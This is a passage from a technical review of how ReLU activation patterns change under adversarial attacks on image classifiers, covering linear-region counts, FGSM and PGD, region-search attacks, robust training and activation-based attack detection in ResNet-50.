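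They repeated the comparison on networks trained normally, on PGD examples, or with DiffAI, which trains on computed bounds for the network's outputs over a whole set of perturbations. The table gives Sotoudeh and Thakur's published median ratio of the FGSM density to the random density, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) |
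| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) |
| PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) |

On CIFAR-10, the attack crossed more boundaries than noise did for the great majority of images, however the network was trained. The result was weaker on MNIST. There, the attack crossed no more boundaries than noise did for about a quarter of the images in the normally trained network and more than half in the DiffAI network. An attack can therefore succeed without flipping an unusual number of units.

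Even on CIFAR-10, the extra crossings are too few to explain why the attack changes the class. If the density stayed the same, noise 1.78 times as long would cross about as many boundaries as the attack. But *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* reports that noise five times as long as the smallest successful attack rarely changed the class. Its experiments used different networks, so the comparison is rough.

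The ratios do suggest that training matters. In the random network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 units, a gradient step flipped about 65 units and equally long noise about 57, a ratio of only 1.14. Trained networks have a larger ratio, possibly because the filters in their early layers respond to smooth patterns such as edges, though Sotoudeh and Thakur did not test this explanation. Independent noise in each pixel mostly averages out in such a filter. The FGSM perturbation is computed from the same filters, so it should move their pre-activations further and carry more of them past zero.

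### Piece counts in robustly trained networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur also conclude that robustly trained networks have up to five times fewer linear pieces than normally trained ones over the same change in input, and that robust training tends to make networks more linear. The next table gives the median number of pieces in the normally trained network divided by the number in the robustly trained one, so values above 1 mean that the robust network has fewer pieces.

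| Dataset and direction | Normal / DiffAI | Normal / PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 3.05 | 0.88 |
| MNIST, random | 2.50 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 3.37 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 3.43 | 1.51 |

Only DiffAI reduced the number of pieces by close to a factor of five, and only at the upper quartile for FGSM lines on CIFAR-10 (4.94). Its typical reduction was about threefold. PGD training reduced the number of pieces by about a third on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the PGD-trained network had about 14% more pieces than the normal one towards the attack and about 25% more in random directions.

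Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or something else causes both. The MNIST result shows that robust training doesn't always leave a network with fewer pieces.

### One region or one slope

Sotoudeh and Thakur read the linear explanation as assuming that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. Their counts refute this assumption for the networks they tested. But they acknowledge that the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues works under a weaker assumption. The slope only has to stay roughly the same along the line between the two inputs, as it did in the random network, where 57 flips changed the gradient by only 11%.

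They therefore compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient in every piece along the line, weighting each piece by its length. The average error was more than 250%, so the slope was clearly not constant. For comparison, two gradients of equal length that point in opposite directions differ by 200% of that length. If the error is the length of the difference divided by the length of the clean gradient, the gradients along the line must on average be at least 1.5 times as long as the clean one.

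I think this is strong evidence that the gradient isn't constant, but weaker evidence against the linear account of the attack, because the error combines changes in the gradient's length and direction. If the gradient grew to 3.5 times its length without changing direction, the error would be 250%, but the FGSM step would be as good a choice as before, because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components.

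Part of the error may also come from the loss function rather than from flips. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the clean gradient as the one FGSM uses, which is the gradient of the loss. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, this equals the gradient of the score difference multiplied by the probability the network gives to the wrong class. Suppose the network is 90% confident at the clean image. On the way to the decision boundary, the wrong class's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the loss gradient becomes five times as long, an error of 400% even in an exactly linear network. If Sotoudeh and Thakur used the gradient of the class scores instead, this objection does not apply.

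Another experiment in the same paper suggests that most crossings change the slope very little. It concerns integrated gradients, a method that explains a prediction by averaging the gradient along a line, here from a black image to the test image. In the smallest of the three CIFAR-10 networks, the line passed through about 2,600 pieces, but about 137 evenly spaced gradients were enough to come within 5% of the exact average. In the largest, the line passed through 14,100 pieces, and about 270 gradients were enough. These figures leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples. So either neighbouring pieces have similar slopes, or the differences largely cancel. However, the average slope along the line could be far from the slope at the clean image. A direct test would compare the actual change in the class scores with the change calculated from the slope at the clean image.

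### Why PGD leaves the first gradient direction

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 42 pretrained image encoders in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They trained a linear classifier on top of each encoder to recognise 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked it on 994 images. The main budget allowed perturbations with an L2 length of up to 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

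Their starting point is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest competitor at the clean image. Let L be the largest drop in the margin that the clean slope predicts within the budget, D₁ the actual drop after a single full-sized step, and D_k the drop after PGD with k steps. Huang and colleagues define

shortfall: κ = (L − D₁) / L

drift: ρ = (D_k − D₁) / L.

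The shortfall and the drift are both zero in a linear network, because the single step has exactly the effect the slope predicts and no other perturbation within the budget does better. In a ReLU network, a nonzero shortfall therefore means that units flipped along the step, and a positive drift means that units flip somewhere within the budget.

The small network from the beginning shows how drift arises. At the input (0.72, 0.63), with a budget of 0.06 per coordinate, the clean slope predicts a drop of 0.24 in the output. FGSM lowers the output by exactly this amount because no unit flips. PGD with a suitable random start turns unit 2 on and lowers the output by 0.33, so the drift is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. PGD achieves this larger drop with the perturbation (+0.06, −0.06), which is perpendicular to the FGSM step of (−0.06, −0.06).

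Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained encoders. For 600 saved perturbations, they measured the part of PGD's gain perpendicular to the single step. Its rank correlation with the drift after ten steps was 0.982, so PGD gained most over a single step on almost exactly the images where it gained most by moving perpendicular to that step.

A rank correlation doesn't measure what share of the gain came from sideways movement. But under an L2 budget, PGD has few other ways to gain. The single step already reaches the edge of the budget, so PGD can't go any further in that direction. Without moving sideways, it could gain only by stopping earlier, which helps only if the margin starts to recover before the edge.

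In five encoders that Huang and colleagues examined more closely, the median drift after 50 steps ranged from 0.19 to 1.87. At the upper end, PGD added almost twice the drop that the clean slope predicts for the entire attack. Encoders with high drift early on also tended to lose more robustness when the attack ran longer. Across all 42 encoders, the median drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the loss of robustness between 10 and 200 steps. The share of images that survived the ten-step attack had almost no correlation with that loss.

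These measurements also show that an attack's success is a weak test of linearity, since an attack can do as much damage as the linear explanation predicts even when the network is far from linear around the image. If the shortfall and the drift are equal, PGD achieves exactly the drop that the clean slope predicts, however large both are. Huang and colleagues looked for such cases in one encoder, among images on which the ten-step drop was within 10% of the prediction and the clean margin was between one and four times L. The 200-step attack failed on 91.7% of the images where shortfall and drift were both small, but on only 33.3% of those where both were large and cancelled out.

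Huang and colleagues showed that changes of slope matter to strong attacks, but they did not count flips. Their 42 encoders include convolutional ReLU networks, such as ResNets and DenseNets, and many transformers, in which the slope can change smoothly without any unit switching on or off. Even for the ReLU networks, their results cannot establish how much of the effect comes from many small flips and how much from a few influential ones.

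### Units that flip back

The Hamming distance can undercount crossings. In the loan network with the extra unit, the line crosses four boundaries, but the patterns at its two ends differ in only two positions because unit 3 flips and then flips back. Its pre-activation falls over the first two thirds of the line and rises after unit 2 turns off. In general, a unit can flip back only if flips in earlier layers reverse the direction in which its pre-activation changes, so units in the first hidden layer never flip back.

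The folding measure χ of Lewandowski and colleagues is 1 minus the ratio of the largest Hamming distance from the start to the total number of flips. It is zero exactly when no unit flips more than once. For the loan network it is 1 − 3/4, or 1/4. In the opposite direction along the line, the largest distance from the start is only 2, so the measure is 1 − 2/4, or 1/2. *Exploiting Space Folding by Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Pisoni and colleagues, 2026) proves that although the value can depend on the direction, a line without folding in one direction has none in the other.

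The measure needs every activation pattern on the line, and the 2025 paper approximated them with evenly spaced samples. It argued that N samples are always enough for a network with N hidden units, because at most N regions can lie between two inputs. That limit is wrong when units flip back. The loan network, for example, has three units but five regions on the line. Sampling can therefore miss some of the folding.

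Folding seems to grow with both depth and training. In the 2025 experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues spread 60 units across two to ten layers and trained the networks on MNIST. For the random seed that gave the best networks, the correlation between depth and typical folding was 0.987. In the 2026 paper, a network with two layers of 256 units was trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Its folding was lowest before training and rose steadily over 100 passes through the data. Measurements on networks with random weights may therefore underestimate how often units flip back in trained ones.

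The 2026 paper also examines adversarial attacks, but with a quantity derived from the folding measure. It cuts a line into two parts and computes an interaction coefficient,

I = |χ(whole line) − χ(first part) − χ(second part)|.

If we cut the loan line between 1/3 and 1/2, the first part has no folding and the second has a folding of 1/3, so I = |1/4 − 1/3| = 1/12. If we cut it anywhere between 1/2 and 5/6, neither part has folding and I = 1/4. So the coefficient depends on where the cut falls, and Lewandowski and colleagues averaged it over a range of cuts.

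Lewandowski and colleagues expected their folding coefficient to respond to attacks, because they associate folding with ragged decision boundaries that small perturbations can cross easily. They attacked MNIST images of the digits 5 and 7 with FGSM and PGD, then compared pairs in which neither, one or both images had been attacked. For both attacks, the coefficient was highest between clean images. With PGD, it was lowest when both images were attacked. With FGSM, attacking both gave about the same value as attacking one. They report the values only in a plot, multiplied by 100 to make them visible. They state no attack budget and call the results preliminary.

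It is hard to conclude much about flips from this. A lower coefficient could mean that there is less folding or that the folding in the two parts adds up more evenly. The experiment also did not test random noise, which might lower the coefficient too. And a line between a 5 and a 7 is much longer than the line from a digit to its adversarial version.

How often units flip back during an attack therefore remains unknown. Pre-activations are less likely to change direction along a shorter line, but the large gradient changes that Sotoudeh and Thakur found suggest that some do. ExactLine finds every crossing and records its layer, so comparing its count with the Hamming distance between the two images' activation patterns could answer the question, but Sotoudeh and Thakur reported only the number of pieces.

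## Flip rates near to and far from the decision boundary

Images near the decision boundary change class under a shorter perturbation than images far from it, so researchers can compare their flip counts in two ways. They can perturb every image by the same amount and check whether more units flip for images near the boundary, or they can perturb each image just far enough to change its class and count the flips. The two comparisons can give different answers for the same network, because a longer perturbation usually flips more units wherever the image lies.

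### Equal perturbations and smallest perturbations

In the random network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, the output weights have random signs. Knowing that the output is close to zero therefore reveals almost nothing about how many pre-activations are close to zero, and region boundaries are equally dense near to and far from the decision boundary. The table gives the expected flips for a perturbation in a direction chosen without regard to the weights. (A step along the gradient flips about 14% more at each of these lengths.)

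| Decision distance | Random networks with a smaller distance | Flips at length 1 | Flips at a length equal to the decision distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 25% | 57 | 18 |
| 0.67 | 50% | 57 | 39 |
| 1.15 | 75% | 57 | 66 |
| 2.00 | 95% | 57 | 115 |

The flip count in the last column rises sixfold from top to bottom only because the perturbations get longer. Every row has about 57 flips per unit of perturbation length.

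A different problem with the fixed-size comparison is that it can include flips that happen after the class has changed, which cannot have helped to change it. For an input at distance 0.32 from the decision boundary, a perturbation of length 1 is more than three times as long as the shortest one that reaches the boundary. If it points straight at the boundary, about 39 of its 57 flips happen after the class changes. A fixed-size count should therefore record where along the step each flip occurs.

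The distinction matters most when researchers compare normal networks with adversarially trained ones. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured decision distances around 100 CIFAR-10 test images in residual networks and found that adversarial training moves the boundary further from the images. In the networks of Sotoudeh and Thakur, PGD training also reduced the number of linear pieces by about a third over the same change in input. If it also doubled the decision distance, the smallest successful perturbation would cross about a third more region boundaries than in the normal network, although a perturbation of fixed size would cross fewer. Researchers could therefore correctly report either an increase or a decrease in flips, depending on which perturbation they measured.

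An image usually has many perpendicular perturbations that change its class and are nearly as short as the shortest one, and these may flip different units. Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the class, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly as they added directions.

### When the class changes inside one region

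The certificate of Singla and Feizi compares two distances from an input x. With two classes and a score difference f, they are

d_D = |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, the distance to the decision boundary if no unit flips

d_R = the smallest |z_i(x)| / ‖∇z_i(x)‖ over all units i, the distance to the nearest region boundary.

When d_D is no larger than d_R, the nearest adversarial example can be reached without flipping any activation, and *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that d_D is the exact distance to the decision boundary. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds that adversarial examples inside the region are easiest to find when the region is large and the output is either close to zero or very sensitive to the input.

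An input can fail this condition and still need no flip. One example is the input (0.75, 0.63) in the small network from the beginning, where z₁ = 0.38, z₂ = 0.02 and f = 0.30.

| Input | d_D | d_R | True decision distance | Flips on the shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60) | 0.020 | 0.071 | 0.020 | none |
| (0.75, 0.63) | 0.059 | 0.014 | 0.059 | none |
| (0.72, 0.63) | 0.106 | 0.007 | 0.065 | unit 2 turns on |

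At (0.75, 0.63), unit 2's boundary is four times closer than the decision boundary. However, the shortest step to the decision boundary, (+0.012, −0.058), doesn't turn unit 2 off, because it moves away from that unit's boundary and raises z₂ from 0.02 to 0.09.

What decides whether a particular attack flips a unit is the distance to that unit's boundary in the direction of the attack. If u is a direction of length 1, unit i reaches zero after a distance of

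t_i = −z_i / (∇z_i · u),

and a negative value means that the unit moves away from zero. In many dimensions, most units' slopes are nearly perpendicular to u, so t_i is usually far larger than the shortest distance to the same boundary. In the random network above, the nearest region boundary is only about 0.0001 away, but along a direction chosen without regard to the weights the first flip comes after about 0.017, roughly 140 times as far. Comparing d_D with d_R therefore greatly underestimates how often an attack can succeed without flips.

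Singla and Feizi do not report how often the nearest adversarial example lay inside the input's region. They tested their certificate on MNIST and found that for some images it was close to the length of the perturbation found by DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the resulting boundary. When the two are close, the bound is tight for that image, but the nearest adversarial example could still be inside or outside the region. Recording whether d_D or d_R was smaller would have added almost no computation, since the certificate took about 0.004 seconds to compute in one of their larger MNIST networks, although that count would still miss inputs like (0.75, 0.63).

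Another way to identify attacks that flip no units is to prove that no unit can flip within a given radius. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) bounds the number of linear regions in a ball around an image by 2^C, where C is the number of units that might flip there. When C is zero, the whole ball lies in one region, and the paper counts the data points for which this happens. Any attack that succeeds within such a ball flips no units. The bound soon becomes very loose as C grows, since ten uncertain units already allow 1,024 regions.

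### Attacks that search over activation patterns

When the smallest perturbation ends in another linear region, an attacker has to choose which units to flip to find it. Croce and Hein search the regions directly in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018). The network is linear within each region, so finding the shortest perturbation that ends in a given region with a different class is a convex problem, which standard software solves exactly. Under an L2 norm, this problem is a quadratic programme. One constraint per hidden unit keeps the point inside the region, and further constraints keep the pixels in their allowed range.

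Croce and Hein solve this problem in a sample of regions, because there are far too many to search them all. They pick random points around the image and around the best perturbations found so far, and search the region that contains each point. They choose the distance of these points uniformly, because points spread evenly through a high-dimensional ball would almost all lie near its surface. Moving from the best region found so far to its neighbours doesn't work well, because the best point in a region usually lies where several unit boundaries meet, and the number of neighbours grows roughly exponentially with the number of units that are exactly at zero. With their settings, each run searches at most 1,531 regions, starting with the image's own region, which sometimes already contains the best solution.

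On two small MNIST networks, with 50 and 65 hidden units, they compared the results with the provably smallest perturbations for 50 images. Their search found the smallest perturbation every time. DeepFool's perturbations were 12% and 14% too long on average, and about 60% too long in the worst case. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses many gradient steps to trade off length against misclassification, produced perturbations that were 3% and 7% too long.

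The larger networks had 1,024 units in each hidden layer, and no exact solution was available for them. For normally trained networks, the table shows how much longer, on average, the perturbations found by DeepFool (listed first) and Carlini–Wagner (listed second) were than those found by the region search.

| Hidden layers | MNIST | German traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7%, 2.9% | 8.7%, 6.4% | 5.6%, 9.0% |
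| 5 | 12.0%, 2.1% | 22.2%, 3.4% | 9.6%, 8.2% |
| 10 | 18.8%, −1.1% | 34.6%, 2.3% | 21.2%, 7.3% |

The region search starts from DeepFool's result and so can never do worse, which makes the comparison with Carlini–Wagner more informative. The gain over Carlini–Wagner is below 10% in every network, so an attack that recomputes the gradient often enough comes close to the result of searching over patterns. The distances found are still only upper bounds on the decision distance. When Croce and Hein reran their search on 79 images where Carlini–Wagner had found a clearly smaller perturbation, seven runs in total were enough to find a still smaller one on 24 of them. A flip count at the "smallest" perturbation therefore depends on the attack, and in a ten-layer network, a count based on DeepFool would come from perturbations about 20–35% longer than necessary.

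In *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, Yu and Gao (2024) keep the gradient steps but add information about units that could switch. They multiply each unit's pre-activation by a variable ν, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and calculate how the output would respond if ν could change independently of the image. For example, at (0.72, 0.63) in the small network, unit 2 is off and contributes nothing to the ordinary gradient. But its output weight is −3, so turning it on and raising its pre-activation above zero would lower f. Yu and Gao's rule therefore favours switching it on, and does so more strongly because its pre-activation is only 0.01 below zero.

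There may be no image with the pattern given by these variables. The attack therefore optimises the image together with continuous versions of the variables, and adds a penalty whenever a variable differs from the unit's actual state. The penalty is proportional to the unit's distance from its region boundary, the quantity minimised in d_R, so it is small for a unit that is about to flip and large for one far from zero. While the variable and the state differ, the penalty also pulls the image towards the unit's boundary.

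This attack did about as well as PGD on normally trained networks and much better on adversarially trained ones. In an MNIST network, adversarial training cut PGD's success rate from 96.8% to 4.9%, while the new attack still succeeded on 27.9% of the images. Each iteration took about 17 times as long as a PGD iteration on MNIST and six times as long on ImageNet, where Yu and Gao used the extra variables only for the last layer. In a separate test on random networks, the results got worse when they stopped the objective from influencing the activation variables, so the information about possible switches helped.

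Adversarially trained MNIST networks also stand out in Croce and Hein's results. With one hidden layer, DeepFool's perturbations were on average more than twice as long as those from the region search, compared with 16% longer without adversarial training. Adversarial training changed this gap much less on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and slightly reduced it on CIFAR-10. MNIST was also the dataset on which Sotoudeh and Thakur's PGD-trained network had more linear pieces than the normal one. So the local slope seems to be an unusually poor guide in adversarially trained MNIST networks, although some of Yu and Gao's advantage might disappear against PGD with many random restarts. Neither Croce and Hein nor Yu and Gao count the flips in their successful attacks.

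### Are region boundaries denser near decision boundaries?

If region boundaries cluster along the decision boundary, images close to it should have higher flip rates even at equal perturbation size. The closest test comes from Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on MNIST and calculated the radius of the largest ball that fits inside a region. They did this for three kinds of region:

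- regions that contain a test image
- regions where the class changes on the line from a test image to the average image of another class
- regions where the class changes on the line from a test image to its PGD version.

Regions at the decision boundary between an image and another class's average were usually narrower than those around test images. Zhang and Wu argue that this is because a curved decision boundary requires a finer approximation. But the regions where PGD crossed the decision boundary were closer in width to those around test images. This suggests that an attack can change the class without passing through an unusually dense band of region boundaries.

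Distance from the data could also explain the narrow regions, without any special role for the decision boundary. The ordinary crossing points lie between classes, far from any real image, while PGD stays close to the image it started from. Zhang and Wu note that Novak and colleagues found in 2018 that regions are larger near the data than away from it. Lines between two images of the same class would distinguish the two explanations, since the midpoints of these lines also lie away from the data but usually not near a change of class.

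Training also affects how the regions are arranged. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made regions at the ordinary decision boundary narrower. In a smaller network with 20 units per layer, Zhang and Wu plotted a two-dimensional slice of the input space and saw many region boundaries concentrated around the decision boundary after training with dropout. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's pre-activations to a common mean and spread, produced the narrowest regions overall. Centring the pre-activations brings more of them close to zero, so this result fits the earlier approximation that, for small shifts, the flip probability is proportional to the density of pre-activations at zero.

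A narrow region can still be long enough to contain points that the network assigns to different classes. Zhang and Wu searched for such points in the region around each of 1,000 test images. In networks trained without dropout or batch normalisation, the average region contained points from 8.8 of the ten classes at the lower of two learning rates, but only 1.1 at the higher rate. They point out that the result at the lower rate contradicts Hanin and Rolnick's conjecture that a network is unlikely to classify two points in the same region differently.

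These other classes may be far from the test image, though. For each class, Zhang and Wu located the point in the region where the network gives that class the highest probability. In the low-learning-rate network, the furthest of these points was on average 23.8 from the test image, more than two fifths of the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. The nearest point of another class could be much closer, so this figure measures the region's extent, not the decision distance. Croce and Hein's quadratic programme would give the decision distance, because it finds the shortest class-changing perturbation within a region.

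Another test is to count the pieces of the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, this boundary is flat inside each linear region and can bend only where it enters another, so a boundary that runs through many small regions has many flat pieces. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) counts these pieces exactly and shows one boundary with 491 and another with 254. The paper leaves open how this number relates to the total number of linear regions during training. If the number of pieces grew while the total number of regions stayed the same, more of the regions would have to lie along the boundary.

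Paiton and colleagues found that the decision boundary was more curved between an image and its adversarial version than between two test images. This reverses the order in Zhang and Wu, who found narrower linear regions at the ordinary boundary. But curvature is calculated from second derivatives, which are zero inside every linear region, so it cannot replace a count of region boundaries.

Even a reliable density would not measure how much the flips matter. Zhang and Wu compared the slopes of nearby regions, moving up to 0.2 from each test image in directions that leave the class scores unchanged to first order. The slopes pointed in very similar directions, but this may not hold for attacks, which move in directions that change the scores. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) compares region density with a direct measure of nonlinearity and finds that density is a fragile measure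 for modern networks with many more parameters than they need. As such networks grow, neighbouring regions become more alike, so more boundaries need not make the function much less linear.

### Vanishing gradients far from the boundary

Flip rates can also appear to depend on distance from the decision boundary because the attack fails. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, used FGSM to find decision boundaries in networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they trained a network well past the point of lowest test loss, inputs far from the boundary increasingly had tiny loss gradients, and the computer rounded many of these to zero, which made FGSM much less effective.

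Cross-entropy loss alone can produce this effect, because its gradient shrinks with the probability of the wrong class. If the correct class scores m higher than the wrong class, that probability is 1/(1 + e^m), which is about 0.00005 at m = 10 and about two billionths at m = 20. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so small values do not weaken the attack unless they round to zero. The sign of a component that rounds to zero is also zero, so FGSM leaves that pixel unchanged.

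If this happens to every pixel, no unit flips. A comparison at a fixed nominal budget would then show a flip rate of zero for distant images and a positive rate for images near the boundary. The loss function would cause this difference, since the class scores could still change steeply at the distant images. Recording the actual length of each perturbation would reveal the problem, and attacking the score difference instead of the loss avoids it.

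Zero gradients also complicate a more direct link between activation patterns and robustness. In *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2022) counted the different activation patterns that training images produce in the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. In one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, nearly every image had its own pattern. Another network with the same architecture, but trained with a smaller batch size, had only about 350 patterns for 50,000 images (0.7%). The two networks had similar test accuracy, but the one with few patterns was more robust to FGSM and PGD. Across 947 networks, having fewer patterns was correlated with higher robustness in most combinations of architecture and dataset.

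The relation also held for individual images. Test images that shared a penultimate-layer pattern with at least one training image resisted attacks better than those with a new pattern. Images with new patterns may lie closer to the decision boundary, which would make them easier to fool at any fixed budget. However, some of the failed PGD attacks had a zero gradient, which gives no direction for changing the image, so part of the measured robustness may be due to the attack method. Park and colleagues compared patterns between different images, not between an image and its attacked version, so their results do not give a flip rate.

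### A test that controls for size

None of these studies measures how the flip rate changes with decision distance at a fixed perturbation size. This would first require a good estimate of each image's decision distance. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) warns that linear approximations of this distance can be quite unreliable in networks with nonlinear activation functions. It instead finds the boundary along a chosen direction by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval in which the class changes. The paper calls these boundary points "flip points", but the term refers to a change of class, not of a unit's state. A strong attack on the score difference, with several restarts and then bisection, would give a usable upper bound on the distance.

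The researchers could then perturb every image by the same L2 length, once with the attack and once with random noise, and plot each layer's flip rate against the decision distance. Repeating this at several lengths, including some shorter than most decision distances, would keep flips beyond the decision boundary from dominating the result. If region boundaries are no denser near the decision boundary, the noise curve should be flat, as in the random network. If the attack curve slopes while the noise curve is flat, the cause would be the direction of the attack's perturbations.

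ExactLine would allow a second comparison within each image, by listing every crossing on the line from the image to the nearest known point on the decision boundary and for the same distance beyond it. If crossings concentrate around the decision boundary, their density would peak in the middle of the line. If the density kept rising on the far side, that would suggest that it depends on distance from the data instead. Weighting each crossing by how much it changes the slope would show whether such a peak affects the output.

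## Detecting attacks from on and off states in ResNet-50

Counting flips requires both the clean image and its attacked version, but a detector in real use receives only one image and has to detect tampering from that image's activation pattern. Jamil, King and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works in *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, using ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

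The experiment used the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and two attacked versions of each. The first version was made with FGSM at ε = 0.01, which is about two and a half steps of an 8-bit image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The second came from DAmageNet, a public set of adversarial images made from the same photographs. The attack used to make DAmageNet shifts the network's attention, as shown by a heat map, from the important part of the picture to something irrelevant. DAmageNet's images look more altered than the FGSM ones, and they fool many different networks.

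For every image, Jamil and colleagues recorded which units were on in 17 ReLU layers. The first four layers have 802,816 units each, the next four have half that number, the next six a quarter of it and the last three an eighth, for a total of 6.3 million. These sizes match the outputs of the network's first layer and its 16 blocks. ResNet-50 also applies ReLUs inside each block, so the recorded pattern is only part of the full activation pattern, and two images with the same recorded pattern could still lie in different linear regions.

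Many units in the early layers never changed state. More than 10% of the units in layer 2 and more than 15% in layer 3 were on for every clean image, and more than 10% in layers 1 and 4 were off for every clean image. Almost all of these units kept the same state for all 50,000 FGSM images.

### Choosing the units and counting their votes

For each unit, let P be the share of clean images that turn it on and Q the share of attacked images that do. A perfect discriminator would have P = 1 and Q = 0, or the reverse. The largest difference between P and Q in any unit was about 0.6 for FGSM and about 0.4 for DAmageNet.

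This difference determines how well a single unit works as a detector. Suppose half of the images are attacked, and the detector calls an image clean whenever the unit is on. It is then right with probability

(P + 1 − Q) / 2 = (1 + P − Q) / 2,

which is 80% for a difference of 0.6 and 70% for a difference of 0.4.

Jamil and colleagues therefore combined units. They set a threshold λ and kept every unit that was on for at least a fraction λ of the clean images and off for at least a fraction λ of the attacked ones, or vice versa. The detector accepts a new image as clean if at least half of the selected units are in the state they were in for most clean images.

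They selected units on 40,000 images of each kind, chose λ on another 5,000 and tested the detector on the remaining 5,000. With FGSM, the strictest threshold that left any units was 0.77, and five units passed it. Two in layer 9 were mostly on for clean images and off for attacked ones, while three in layer 10 showed the reverse. Using only these five of the 6.3 million units, the detector classified 83% of the validation images correctly.

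That is impressive for so few units, but it is below the accuracy of about 92% that a majority vote would reach if five units, each right 77% of the time, made independent errors. The units must often be wrong about the same images. Units at neighbouring positions in a convolutional layer apply the same weights to overlapping parts of the image, which could produce these shared errors.

Larger votes did better.

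| | FGSM | DAmageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold λ used for the test | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Validation accuracy | 90.98% | 90.38% |
| Test accuracy | 89.84% | 90.81% |

For FGSM, a threshold of 0.51 gave a slightly higher validation accuracy of 91.14%, but it needed many more units. At 0.54, a unit can qualify by classifying only 54% of the images in each group correctly, so the detector gets much of its accuracy from the number of votes. Below 0.5, the rule also admits units that are on for exactly half of the images in each group and carry no information. This helps explain why the number of selected units fell sharply between thresholds of 0.45 and 0.51.

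The accuracy figures assume equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On the FGSM validation images, the vote at λ = 0.54 flagged 96.0% of the attacked images but also 14.1% of the clean ones. If 100 of every 10,000 images were attacked, it would flag about 96 of them and nearly 1,400 clean images, so about one in sixteen flagged images would be an attack.

Layer 2 supplied the most selected units for FGSM at both 0.51 and 0.54. Its size gives it an advantage over the later layers, but layers 1, 3 and 4 are just as large and supplied fewer. The five most reliable units, however, were in layers 9 and 10.

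The selection rule also affects this ranking. A unit that is on for 2% of clean images and 12% of attacked images responds clearly to the attack, but it fails every threshold above 0.5 because it is off for most images of both kinds. A layer containing only such units would contribute nothing to the vote, even if it were informative.

### Why a change in share is not a flip rate

The shares P and Q ignore which attacked image came from which clean one, so they do not give a flip rate.

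Let a be the share of images for which the attack turns a unit off, and b the share for which it turns the unit on. Then

flip rate = a + b

change in share = Q − P = b − a.

Flips in opposite directions add up in the flip rate and cancel in the change in share. The table shows four invented units.

| Unit | On when clean | On when attacked | Turned off | Turned on | Flip rate | Accuracy as a detector |
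|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| D | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Unit C flips for every image, but it is useless for detecting attacks because its state without the attack is unavailable to the detector. If unit C is on, the image is equally likely to be a clean image that turns it on or an attacked image whose clean version turned it off. Unit D never flips and is also useless. Units A and B are equally good for detection, although B flips far more often.

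The change in share is a lower bound on the flip rate, so each of the five units selected at λ = 0.77 flipped for at least 54% of the training images. In the Gaussian model, random noise of any size flips a unit less often than that, so FGSM must have pushed these five units mostly in one direction. But they are the most extreme of 6.3 million units, so they are weak evidence about the typical one.

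The shares could be a misleading measure of disturbance. DAmageNet images look more heavily altered than the FGSM images, yet the shares differ less, possibly because DAmageNet flips many units in different directions for different images. Jamil and colleagues had both patterns for every photograph and could have checked this by comparing them pair by pair, but they reported only the group shares.

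### Reading a single late layer

The follow-up paper, *Hamming Similarity and Graph Laplacians for Class Partitioning and Adversarial Image Detection* (Jamil, Liu and colleagues, 2023), reports accuracies above 95% on two tasks, only one of which concerns attacks.

In the first task, they compared clean images of two classes by Hamming similarity, the fraction of selected units that are in the same state for both images. They put these similarities in a matrix A and formed the Laplacian L = D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of A's row sums. The eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue of L gives each image a number, and the sign of that number splits the images into two groups, with high similarity within each group and low similarity between them. With 1,000 selected units per layer, this method separated photographs of tench (a fish) from photographs of thunder snakes with 60%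 accuracy in layer 1, 90% in layer 10 and 99% in layer 17.

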